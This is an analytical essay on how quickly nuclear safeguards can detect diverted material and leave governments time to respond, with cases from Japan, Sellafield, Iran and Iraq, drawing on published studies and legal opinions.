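3. For a diversion that starts on January 1, the average lag equals the average inspection date, which is 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months. Every other start date up to b gives the same average, and later ones give less because the stocktaking is near.

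The inspector cannot improve on this if the state chooses its start date equally well. The state's best plan is to start the diversion on January 1 with a probability of 1/e, about 37%, and otherwise to pick a random date before August 19, with later dates more likely. Against this plan, no inspection date brings the average lag below 4.4 months.

Diamond solved the game for any number of inspections in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982), and Avenhaus and Krieger give the full proof for a single inspection in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020). The mathematics also applies to an engineer deciding when to check machines that may fail unnoticed.

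Random inspection timing reduces the average detection lag from 6 months to 4.4, but increases the longest possible lag from 6 months to almost a year. If an inspection falls on January 3 and the state starts diverting material on January 4, the diversion could go unnoticed until the end of December.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how long the state needs to make a weapon. If it needs seven months, a fixed mid-year inspection always catches it in time. With the random date, the state can start on June 1 and have a 54% chance that the inspection has already taken place, which would give it the seven months it needs. If it needs only four months, it can wait until the last possible inspection date, August 19, has passed and be certain of finishing. The random date reduces its chances only if it needs between 4.4 and 6 months. At five months, its chance of success falls from 100% to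 88%.

The inspection schedule with the shortest average lag may be a poor one when a violation must be detected by a deadline to prevent harm. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspectors who want to detect a violation as early as possible from those who must detect it within a critical time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models the second case, which is closer to the task of safeguards and in which detection after the critical time is too late to serve the agreement's purpose.

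### What later models add

Diamond assumes that inspections never miss a diversion, but *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) allows for ones that do. With one random inspection a year, the average lag becomes 12 × e^(−p) months, where p is again the detection probability. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for one and two inspections.

| Detection probability per inspection | Average lag, one random inspection a year | Average lag, two random inspections a year |
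|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 90% | 4.9 months | 3.0 months |
| 20% | 9.8 months | 8.3 months |

Avenhaus and Krieger apply the model to a spent fuel store, assuming a conversion time of three months. Even with one perfect inspection a year, the average lag between diversion and detection exceeds three months. A second perfect inspection each year brings it below that. At the 20% level, adding a second inspection shortens the average lag by only six weeks.

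Inspectors may also have to choose from a short list of dates, for example because they travel with colleagues from another agency. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, shows that the average lag is 5.5 months with three evenly spaced dates to choose from and 4.7 months with twelve, so a dozen possible dates provide most of the benefit of a wider choice.

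Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, add false alarms. In their model, a state that sees a false alarm knows the year's only inspection is over, so it can start diverting at once with no further inspection that year. By their formula, a false-alarm probability of 5% with no missed diversions lengthens the average detection lag by only about a day and a half. But they assume that both sides can immediately tell a false alarm from a real one, which can take years in a real plant.

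Letting the state see the inspectors is more damaging, because it removes the entire gain from random timing. The state then has two sensible options: to start on January 1, or to wait for the inspection and start straight afterwards. If the inspection falls at time t, measured in years, the lag is t in the first case and 1 − t in the second. A state that tosses a coin between them gets an average lag of half a year whatever date the inspector picks, the same as if the inspector had announced a mid-year visit in advance. If an inspection detects a diversion only with probability p, the average becomes 12/(1 + p) months, or 6.3 months when p is 90%. A second perfect inspection brings the average down to four months, the same as with two fixed visits at equal intervals.

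The inspector could also decide on each visit only after the one before, a sequential version studied in *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005). This approach has little practical appeal, because an inspectorate has to divide its staff among many plants in advance and learns nothing new about the state's plans from an inspection that finds nothing.

### Unannounced inspections in practice

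A state normally knows when foreign inspectors have entered one of its plants. The result for visible inspections is therefore more realistic for human visits, unless the state must set the diversion date long in advance. Diamond's lower figure applies better to checks the state cannot observe, such as a sensor that takes readings at secret times.

These timing models leave out another advantage of surprise. A state that doesn't know when inspectors are coming has less time to borrow material or install dummies, so each visit has a higher probability p of revealing a diversion. A higher p shortens the average lag with repeated visits, T/p, even if the number of visits stays the same.

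The IAEA uses short-notice and no-notice random inspections for this purpose. *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013) describes how they work. The IAEA agrees the number of inspections and the notice period with the state but does not disclose the dates. The operator regularly posts its stock figures and operating data to an electronic mailbox. When inspectors arrive, they compare the plant with what the operator declared before it knew they were coming.

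Curtis and colleagues point out that an operator can use even a short notice period to remove or disguise undeclared material, and can then gain more time by keeping inspectors at the gate. Inspectors may have to wait for a government escort, sit through safety training or stay out of an area because of contamination. Some of these delays are legitimate, so inspectors cannot treat each one as evidence of cheating.

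In states with the broader conclusion, the IAEA can also replace some scheduled inspections at some plants with random, unannounced ones. Three scheduled visits between yearly stocktakings leave gaps of at most three months. If two perfect random visits replaced them, the average lag before detection would be 2.6 months for a state that could not see the inspectors and four months for one that could. Surprise can therefore make up for a lost visit only if it also improves detection. Curtis and colleagues think random inspections make safeguards more effective and cheaper, but they give no measurements of how much sooner inspectors find anything.

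### Why complete books can miss a loss

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, so they have a reasonable chance of noticing that one is missing once they look. In a reprocessing plant, however, plutonium flows through tanks and pipes as a liquid, and the operator can only estimate the amount from volumes and samples. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore almost never exactly zero.

The Rokkasho plant in Japan was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel is about 1% plutonium, so about 8,000 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant annually. If the measurements are accurate to between 0.5% and 1%, 40 to 80 kg of that remains in doubt, or 5 to 10 significant quantities (SQ). The uncertainty would be this large even if the plant's records were complete and nobody had falsified them.

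Inspectors set an alarm threshold to decide when a gap is suspicious. This calculation treats the 1% error, 80 kg here, as one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely errors scatter. To keep false alarms to 5%, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 132 kg. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect from the accounts is therefore 3.29 standard deviations, or 263 kg. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same formula in 1990 and estimated 246 kg for Rokkasho, more than 30 SQ.

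The result is much worse for a single SQ. A loss of 8 kg raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A state that took one SQ a year would go 16 years on average before its first alarm, compared with 20 years if it took nothing.

A later stocktaking will not reveal a loss that inspectors missed in an earlier year, because each new balance starts from the stock measured at the end of the last one. Adding up the balances over several years can reveal a steady loss, but measurement errors that are always in the same direction add up too.

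Inspectors cannot simply lower the alarm threshold either, because false alarms would become much more frequent. In the Rokkasho example, a threshold low enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would also trigger an alarm in 88% of the years in which nothing was missing. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the detection system. Lyman would still accept more false alarms, because people put up with much stricter airport checks after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

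A state can exploit this uncertainty by keeping its removals within the expected error, a method the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". For a time, the IAEA used a looser target at such plants, based on what the instruments could detect. Lyman says it had apparently dropped this target by 1991. Some observers took the change as a sign of stricter standards, but Lyman suspects it also made the weakness of the accounts less visible.

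### The discrepancies in Japan

Japan cooperates closely with the IAEA, which has never accused it of withholding information to divert material. Japanese plants therefore test accountancy under favourable conditions. The accounts below come mainly from Lyman, a longstanding critic of plutonium fuel, but the amounts and dates were public.

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai opened in 1988 to make reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Powder soon began to collect in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium. PNC, the plant's operator, built a system with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to measure the trapped powder without opening the equipment, but the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

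By 1994 the gap had reached 69 kg, or more than 8 SQ. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, an uncertainty of 15% was about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of an SQ. It wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder, but PNC resisted. The dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made it public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant down, spent $100 million removing and replacing old gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg, though still not below one SQ. This partial answer came more than two years after the disclosure and eight years after the plant opened, compared with the IAEA's timeliness goal of one month for this material.

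Tokai also had between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium in fuel scrap, according to press reports from the mid-1990s. Much of the scrap was impure, and instruments measured it with an error of 10% to 50%, compared with an international standard of 4%. At 10%, the error on 150 kg is 15 kg, or almost 2 SQ. A diversion would have to exceed 6 SQ to have a 95% chance of being detected. In 1998 PNC agreed to a five-year programme to make the scrap uniform enough to measure properly. Lyman found no public account of how the programme ended.

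The largest discrepancy was at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which had been running since 1977. In January 2003 Japan reported that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel should have contained, a gap of about 25 SQ and nearly 3% of all the plutonium processed there. A few months later it revised the figure to 59 kg, which is still more than 7 SQ. It attributed 106 kg of the difference to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. The explanation is plausible, because reactor operators calculate the plutonium in spent fuel rather than measure it directly, and some plutonium always ends up in waste. But Lyman questions how Japan could give such precise figures for materials so hard to measure.

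For years, neither Japan nor the IAEA could have shown from the accounts alone that nobody had taken plutonium, though none of this is evidence that anyone had. Rokkasho was supposed to do better, and the IAEA and its partners spent 15 years designing safeguards for it. But Shirley Johnson, who had led the project at the IAEA, said in 2006 that an error of 0.7% or 0.8% would still be too large for the accounts to reveal the loss of one SQ. She said the IAEA had always known this and compensated by continuously monitoring all major flows of nuclear material.

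### Closing the books every week

Measurement error grows with the amount of material that has passed through the plant since the last balance. Near-real-time accountancy limits this error by drawing up balances more often, for example every week, so that each one covers much less material.

If Rokkasho processed its 8,000 kg over 50 weeks, each weekly balance would cover 160 kg. A 1% error would be 1.6 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would fall from 263 kg to about 5 kg. They could then detect an abrupt diversion of one SQ within about a week. Miller reached the same conclusion in 1990.

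The calculation leaves out the error in measuring what is inside the equipment. A full stocktaking requires stopping and cleaning out the plant, which takes about a week, so the operator cannot do one every week and has to measure the plutonium as it moves through the process. One such measurement system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%. If the equipment held 100 kg, this uncertainty alone would be 6 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 20 kg, or 2.5 SQ.

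Weekly balances also help less against protracted diversion. If a state takes 160 grams a week, each week's loss is a tenth of the error in that week's balance, so inspectors have to add the balances up. Independent errors partly cancel, and over 50 weeks they total about 11 kg. The probability of an alarm for an 8 kg loss is then about 17%, compared with 6% for a single yearly balance. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they don't cancel, and weekly balances are no better than a yearly one.

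The best practical test was an accident at Britain's THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield. In 2001 the plant's operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, stated that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. A pipe later leaked 83 cubic metres of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or almost 24 SQ. Several safety detectors were faulty. The plant's safeguards staff noticed the first sign in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the plant needed another month to find the leak. Euratom had the same one-month goal as the IAEA and access to the operator's accounts, but apparently noticed nothing sooner.

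The THORP leak was in some ways easier to detect than a diversion, since it was much larger than one SQ and nobody was trying to hide it. But the operator's own inquiry concluded that the accountancy system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. THORP may therefore be better evidence about a plant that claimed to have weekly balances than about how well such balances work. Miller's calculation shows how well the method could detect abrupt diversion, but THORP gives no reason to assume that plants achieve this in practice.

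### Watching from a distance

Remote monitoring shortens the time before inspectors can detect a diversion, mostly where the material comes in countable pieces. In 2008, according to Sokolski, the IAEA left cameras and other sensors unattended for 90 days or more, and at most sites it had no live connection to check whether they were on. With a live link, inspectors in Vienna who checked the images every day could see a removal or a camera failure within a day instead of after three months.

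Cameras are less useful inside a reprocessing plant. They can watch the pond where spent fuel arrives, and seals can protect some tanks, but Kuperman and colleagues note that much of the plant consists of pipes, valves and pumps that neither can cover. Inspectors can instead monitor the process by measuring flow rates, pressures, temperatures or radiation.

Curtis and colleagues propose a system of this kind for plants that make fuel from low-enriched uranium. A camera and a radiation sensor would count the trays of fuel pellets entering each furnace and send the data to the IAEA, which would compare them with the production figures in the operator's mailbox. Extra trays would suggest that the plant was making undeclared fuel. They think the system could work and could monitor the plant in the hours between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' entry. But they expect it to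 be too expensive for the types of plant they studied, and they did not test how much sooner it would reveal a violation.

Even when data arrive faster, the IAEA needs time to investigate anomalies. If a camera goes dark or the tray count is too high, the agency has to ask the operator for a reason, check the answer and perhaps send someone to look. An honest operator can help settle the matter quickly, but a government that is diverting material has a strong incentive to delay.

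## Why detection must leave time to respond

Suppose a state diverts plutonium oxide and needs three weeks to make it into weapon components. If inspectors detect the diversion on day 20, other governments have one day left to stop the state from finishing the components. If inspectors detect it on day 5, governments have sixteen days. Either result would meet a standard that required only detection within the three-week conversion time.

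Whether sixteen days would be any more use than one depends on the response time (R).

### From a finding to a response

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board then refers the case to the Security Council, which can make binding demands and impose sanctions.

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that no case up to then had followed the straightforward path in the Statute. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight cases since 1991. A single report settled each of the cases of Romania, South Korea and Egypt, while those of Iraq, North Korea and Iran each took more than a decade of reports.

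Iran's first case shows what takes up the time needed to respond. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a briefing for members of the U.S. Congress. The date of the first special report comes from USIP's *Iran and the IAEA*.

| Date | Step | Months since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian exile group reveals undeclared nuclear sites | 0 |
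| February 2003 | Inspectors visit the enrichment site at Natanz | 6 |
| June 2003 | The director general issues a first special report | 10 |
| September 2003 | The Board calls on Iran to suspend enrichment | 13 |
| November 2003 | The director general reports that Iran has breached its agreement | 15 |
| September 2005 | The Board formally finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| February 2006 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
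| July 2006 | The Council makes the suspension of enrichment binding | 47 |
| December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions | 52 |

The longest gap, 22 months, came after the director general reported the breaches in November 2003. The Board's 2005 finding cited that report, so the Board already had the basic facts. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed IAEA safeguards at the time, wrote an essay in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski 2010) that blames diplomacy for the delay. In October 2003 France, Germany and the United Kingdom persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment voluntarily. In return, Goldschmidt writes, they tacitly agreed not to support sending the case to the Security Council. He thinks that by the time the Council acted, it was too late to stop Iran from ignoring it. Iran disregarded most of the Council's demands, and strict limits on its programme took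 effect only in January 2016.

But the early response was stronger than the table suggests. The October 2003 suspension came about a month after the Board's first resolution, and American intelligence later judged that Iran's military had stopped developing nuclear weapons that autumn. Exposure and the American-led invasion of neighbouring Iraq that spring may both have contributed to this. The suspension was incomplete, and Iran resumed uranium conversion in August 2005, but informal pressure had produced a result long before the formal process did.

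The process can move faster when a state cooperates. Libya had already agreed to give up its weapons programme when its case reached the Board in February 2004, and the case reached the Security Council on April 22. That roughly two-month interval is still longer than the IAEA's conversion times for any unirradiated direct-use material. Cochran doubts that the IAEA's staff could even finish their report to the Board within those times. In Iran's latest case, the Board found non-compliance in June 2025 but took 15 months to report it to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto sanctions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

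These cases mostly concerned undeclared work and unanswered questions about the past. Governments would probably react more quickly if inspectors found that enough plutonium for a bomb had gone missing the week before. They can also act without the Security Council. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, but even this followed months of consultations with the United States over the intelligence.

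Goldschmidt would speed up the response by having the Security Council agree on it before anyone knows which state it will apply to. If a non-compliant state failed to cooperate, the IAEA could ask for wider inspection rights and the Council would grant them automatically. If the state had not fully complied within 60 days, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If it still refused, its military cooperation with other countries would end.

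Findlay argues that the process cannot be made automatic, because many cases are ambiguous and the IAEA needs room for diplomatic solutions that nobody foresaw. Goldschmidt's plan also depends on the veto-holding powers giving up some of their freedom in advance. But without an agreed response, a state can expect months of argument after it is caught and can plan accordingly.

### Close to a bomb without breaking the rules

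In a 1976 essay that Sokolski reprinted, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that many countries would soon be able to come "within hours of a bomb" without plainly violating their agreements, a problem that faster inspections could not solve.

His argument starts from the fact that safeguards look for diversion. A state that separates plutonium from spent fuel, declares it and stores it under inspection has diverted nothing. Meanwhile, its scientists can design a bomb and test the non-nuclear parts, since agreements on nuclear cooperation did not forbid this. The first clear violation may then come when the state takes the plutonium out of the store, with very little work left to do. Even an immediate alarm would be too late, because the detection lag (L) would be zero but the time to irreversible harm (H) would be shorter than any realistic response.

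Wohlstetter compared a state that kept within the export rules of 1976 with the United States in the spring of 1947. The American plutonium bombs were in pieces then. A skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the United States had no such team. Yet the world regarded it as the only nuclear power, and a state that kept within the 1976 rules could be closer to exploding a bomb than the United States was.

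American exports were making this easier. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, the United States sent 104 kg of separated plutonium to Japan and 349 kg to West Germany for research, or 13 and almost 44 significant quantities (SQ). It also sent both countries high-enriched uranium. At the same time, it refused to export plants that could make these materials, arguing that such plants brought a country too close to a weapon.

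Even a government with no plans for a bomb could build up plutonium for electricity and then change its mind in a crisis, when its neighbours would have the least time to react. Wohlstetter concluded that safeguards had to reveal a government's approach to a bomb "in time for other governments to do something about it". He thought this was impossible for materials that were only days or hours from use in a weapon, and that suppliers should therefore keep those materials out of countries without nuclear weapons.

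The argument's weak point is how much it infers from capability. Wohlstetter himself noted that earlier forecasts of rapid nuclear spread had been wrong because they ignored whether governments wanted the bomb. Japan and Germany have not built one in the half century since. But this does not show that inspectors would have given enough warning if either had tried.

### The "timely warning" test

In the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, the U.S. Congress made the need for time to respond a legal test. The Act gave the government a say over what other countries did with nuclear material that the United States had exported or that they had produced with American material, equipment or sensitive technology. Many countries needed American consent to reprocess their spent fuel or to take back the plutonium.

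The test applies to reprocessing in plants that had not handled power-reactor fuel before the Act, and to the return of more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Energy may approve such a request only if he and the Secretary of State judge that it will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. In judging this, they must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would be sure to get "timely warning" of a diversion, "well in advance" of when the state could turn the material into a nuclear explosive device.

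The phrase "well in advance" sets a stricter standard than the IAEA's safeguards objective. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, distinguishes timely detection, which the IAEA aims for, from timely warning, which has to leave the United States time to act. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress listed the stages separately, telling the government to work for timely detection of a diversion, timely sharing of information about it, and timely use of internationally agreed procedures in response.

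Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide to John Glenn, the Act's sponsor, later expressed the test as a comparison of times. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, set out his definitions in its 1988 opinion *B-219816*.

- Detection time runs from the diversion to its discovery.
- Conversion time is how long the state needs to make the diverted material into an explosive device.
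- Warning time is conversion time minus detection time.
- Reaction time is how long governments need to put together an effective diplomatic response.

A warning is timely if the warning time is longer than the reaction time. This is the same condition as L + R < H, where H is the conversion time.

The IAEA's timeliness goals are at least as long as its conversion times, so if inspectors took all the time the goals allow, there would be no warning time. Weiss counted conversion up to a finished device, which adds some time for assembly. But the House committee that worked on the bill expected at most a few days or weeks of warning once a country had separated plutonium.

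### Technical facts or political judgement

The committee's original bill would have made reliable detection and timely warning strict conditions for approval. President Carter's administration objected that this could rule out every form of reprocessing and make it harder to negotiate with other countries. Congress then adopted the broader test of proliferation risk, with timely warning as its foremost factor, and dropped the words "reliable detection". According to a Senate report, officials could sometimes approve a request without timely warning if other factors were strong enough.

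In the 1980s, a dispute arose over two approvals that allowed France to send separated plutonium to Japan and, through Germany, to Switzerland. The Department of Energy told Congress that effective IAEA safeguards were in place and that the countries had good non-proliferation credentials. It did not estimate how quickly either country could make a weapon. Glenn asked the GAO whether the law allowed this.

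The executive branch argued that politics could affect the amount of warning. In some countries, American intelligence might learn of a planned diversion before it happened, and good relations might help the United States change the government's mind. If the United States learned of a plan 60 days before a state diverted plutonium metal that would take 10 days to convert, it would have 70 days of warning, while inspectors who came 30 days after the diversion would be 20 days too late. Former officials say that the United States knew of at least some of Iran's secret sites before the exile group revealed them, which gives this view some support.

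Weiss, Glenn and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought that timely warning should be essentially a technical matter, although the Commission agreed that the two approvals would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Greenberg gives the best legal argument for this reading. Officials already weigh a country's alliances, stability and intentions when they judge the overall risk. If they weigh them again under timely warning, the separate test adds nothing, and Congress would have had no reason to put it first. There is also a practical argument, which is that a friendly government can fall and leave the plutonium to its successor.

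In January 1988 the GAO found the executive branch's reading legally permissible, because neither the Act nor its history limited the analysis to technical matters. Everyone agreed that reaction time depends on politics, and the GAO saw no reason why intelligence could not shorten detection time. But it said political factors could not replace a technical estimate of how fast the country could make a weapon. The Department of Energy's reports contained no such estimate, so in the GAO's view they did not do what Congress intended.

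The GAO's compromise is a reasonable way to estimate warning time, since a tip-off from a spy gives governments the same extra days as one from an inspector. It is a less reassuring basis for decisions, because officials can check an estimate of conversion time against what they know of a country's laboratories, but they can't know in advance that their spies will hear of a secret plan.

### How the standard lost its force

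Greenberg, who favours the stricter reading, says the Act was followed by nearly 20 years of "systematic dismantling" by the executive branch. Officials under Carter reviewed each request separately, but in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would give some countries long-term consent in advance.

In 1984, the United States agreed to let Sweden and Norway send spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing without asking again for 30 years. The risk was limited because Britain and France already had nuclear weapons and the plutonium could not return to Sweden or Norway without further American consent. The GAO found that these agreements and a similar one with Finland were legal.

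An agreement with Japan, submitted to Congress in 1987, went much further by allowing reprocessing in Japan itself, including at plants that did not yet exist. In a separate February 1988 report on it, the GAO doubted that anyone could be confident of timely warning for 30 years, because a country's technology, safeguards and relations with the United States might all change. The Senate nevertheless rejected a resolution against the agreement, 53 to 30. By 1996 an agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, had authorized reprocessing at any plant Euratom chose.

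The timely warning test remains in the Act, but Greenberg objects that officials can apply it properly only when they know the current facts, and a 30-year consent gives them no later occasion to apply it. Supporters of long-term consent could answer that allies needed to plan their nuclear industries and would have resented constant American reviews. None of the countries in Greenberg's account has since built a weapon with the plutonium. This suggests that the US government judged their intentions well, but it doesn't show that a warning would have come in time if the government had been wrong.

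### Buying a year in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), lengthened the time Iran would need to make a weapon, because its negotiators could not be sure of a quick response. They used breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, as their measure. The American government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years.

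The two most important limits were on Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type, and only at Natanz. It could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to 3.67%. That amount of gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service.

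A rough calculation shows how these limits add up to about a year.

1. One SQ of high-enriched uranium is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. Producing it from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort.
2. Iran could make about a quarter of the 28 kg from its permitted stock with much less effort, which reduces the total to about 4,400 units.
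3. If an IR-1 delivers about 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them deliver about 4,550. The work would take between eleven and twelve months, provided Iran added no centrifuges.

With the same centrifuges but an unlimited stock of low-enriched uranium, Iran would need only about 1,460 separative work units and could finish in under four months. Limiting only the centrifuges, and not the uranium stock, would therefore have left much less time to respond.

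The deal also shortened the other two times. Electronic seals and online enrichment monitors helped inspectors notice a violation sooner. To speed up the response, the negotiators created a procedure called "snapback" to get around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old United Nations sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote to bring the sanctions back, but could not use its veto to block them.

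#### Why a year, and whether it was enough

American officials argued that a year would be long enough to detect an Iranian rush to build a bomb, try diplomacy and sanctions and, if these failed, use force. The figure was a political judgement about what governments would need and what Iran would accept. It also left some margin, because Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon.

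Critics doubted that a year was enough. In March 2015, former IAEA safeguards chief Olli Heinonen, former CIA director Michael Hayden and analyst Ray Takeyh argued in the *Washington Post* that disputes over access and slow diplomacy could use up the time. Iran's first case supports them, since the Board alone took more than four months after its finding to report Iran to the Security Council. But Iran was not racing for a bomb at declared plants in 2005. If it had tried that under the deal, inspectors would probably have noticed within days or weeks, and the United States would not have had to wait for the Board.

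Other critics pointed out that the limits would expire. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, once the country had more advanced centrifuges. The breakout calculation also covered only known plants, so the deal's protection against a secret enrichment plant would depend on inspectors or intelligence agencies finding it.

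Nobody found out whether a year would have been enough. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran kept to the limits until July 2019, when it began to exceed them openly, step by step. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not invoke snapback until August 28, 2025. The sanctions returned 30 days later, about as fast as the mechanism's designers had intended, but the three governments had taken more than five and a half years to decide to use it.

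### How guards count the minutes

Security engineers who protect nuclear sites against thieves and saboteurs have a stricter rule for alarms. Mary Lynn Garcia of Sandia National Laboratories explains in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001) that an alarm counts only if it leaves the guards enough time to arrive before the intruder finishes. The last place on the intruder's route where an alarm would leave enough time is called the critical detection point. Engineers ignore any sensor beyond it when they calculate the chance of stopping the intruder.

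Suppose guards need five minutes to check an alarm and reach a vault. A thief has to pass three barriers and then remove the material, with a sensor at each stage.

| Place of the sensor | Chance of detection | Time the thief still needs | Does an alarm leave enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 50% | 9 minutes | Yes |
| Building door | 80% | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| Vault door | 95% | 4 minutes | No |
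| Material container | 99% | 1 minute | No |

If the sensors work independently, the thief is almost certain to set off at least one of them. But the guards arrive in time only if the alarm comes from the fence or the building door (the critical detection point). The chance that both of those sensors miss the thief is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, so the guards have a 90% chance of arriving in time.

If the guards needed seven minutes, only the fence sensor would count, and their chance would fall to 50% although every sensor worked as well as before. A better sensor on the container would not help. If the guards again needed only five minutes, a stronger vault door that took the thief two more minutes to open would raise their chance to 99.5%, because the sensor on that door would then leave six minutes and would count.

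A plant manager can time the guards' response in a drill and move the sensors or strengthen the doors accordingly. The IAEA can estimate how long a state needs to convert plutonium, but it has no comparable measurement of how long the Board, the Security Council or the governments that might act without them would take to respond. It therefore cannot tell its inspectors how many of those days to leave for a response.

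## Two tests: Iraq in 1990 and Iran since 2025

Iraq and Iran have both tested the IAEA's timing with uranium that its inspectors had already measured. In 1990 Iraq planned to take its safeguarded reactor fuel just after an inspection and turn it into a bomb. Iran has kept inspectors away from its most highly enriched uranium since June 2025. The two cases give rough values for the detection lag (L), the response time (R) and the time to irreversible harm (H).

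### Iraq's crash programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the high-enriched uranium it had bought as research reactor fuel. Iraq also had a secret programme to enrich its own uranium. In 1988 it formally decided to build nuclear weapons and wanted the first by the summer of 1991. But when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its main enrichment plant was at least a year behind schedule and could not have produced enough uranium for a bomb before 1992.

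In mid-August 1990 Iraq's leaders ordered the diversion of the reactor fuel as a short cut to a weapon, which they demanded within six months, according to David Albright's *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Albright, an American nuclear analyst who took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, describes a plan to extract the uranium from the fuel, enrich some of it further and build one weapon. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official who later defected, said that the weapon designers also considered using the uranium without further enrichment.

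An article published by the Middle East Policy Council, an American policy organization, lists the fuel. The last column follows from its figures.

| Fuel | Uranium | Enrichment | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, from Russia | almost 14 kg | 50% | about 7 kg |
| Lightly irradiated, from France | 11.9 kg | 93% | about 11 kg |
| Other French material | almost 0.5 kg | 93% | about 0.5 kg |

This adds up to about 18.5 kg of uranium-235, or three quarters of a significant quantity (SQ). The enrichment given for the Russian fuel may be too low. At 80%, the total would be about 23 kg, still less than one SQ.

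Iraq could still have made a bomb from it. According to an IAEA inspector cited in the article, the Iraqi design needed a core of about 18 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which at 93% enrichment contains just under 17 kg of uranium-235. To get that much, Iraq would have had to recover about 90% of the uranium-235 in the fuel on the lower estimate, or about three quarters on the higher one. This supports Cochran's complaint that the IAEA sets its SQ values too high.

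The timeliness goals concern the loss of one SQ. Neither the fresh fuel nor the irradiated French fuel reached that amount, so the goals gave the IAEA little reason to check either fuel monthly or quarterly.

### Waiting for the inspectors to leave

Iraq later admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had meant to wait until after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990 to divert all the fuel. It planned to convert the uranium to metal by April 1991 and then reveal a finished bomb to the world.

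| Date | Event | Months since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 1990 | Iraq's leaders order the diversion | 0 |
| November 1990 | The IAEA carries out a routine inspection of the fuel | 3 |
| Mid-January 1991 | The American-led coalition starts bombing Iraq | 5 |
| Mid-February 1991 | The leaders' six-month deadline for a weapon | 6 |
| April 1991 | Planned date for the uranium metal | 8 |
| Summer to end of 1991 | Albright's earliest dates for a finished device | 10 to 16 |
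| August 1995 | General Hussein Kamel defects, and the plan comes to light | 60 |

The order was three months old when the inspectors arrived, but Iraq had not yet taken any fuel, so none was missing. The inspectors could account for the fuel correctly without learning anything about the plan, and better measurements would not have helped.

Iraq's timetable left about five months between the inspection and the finished metal, which fits visits about six months apart. If the next visit was due sooner, Iraq must have been prepared to turn inspectors away. It knew the IAEA's routine well. An Iraqi physicist, Abdul-Wahid Al-Saji, had served as an IAEA inspector, and Hamza said staff at the Tuwaitha research centre rehearsed answers for days before each visit. They led inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the buildings used for secret work. Hamza is the main source for these details, but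 David Kay, who led some of the first inspections after the war, also said Iraq had manipulated the IAEA's checks.

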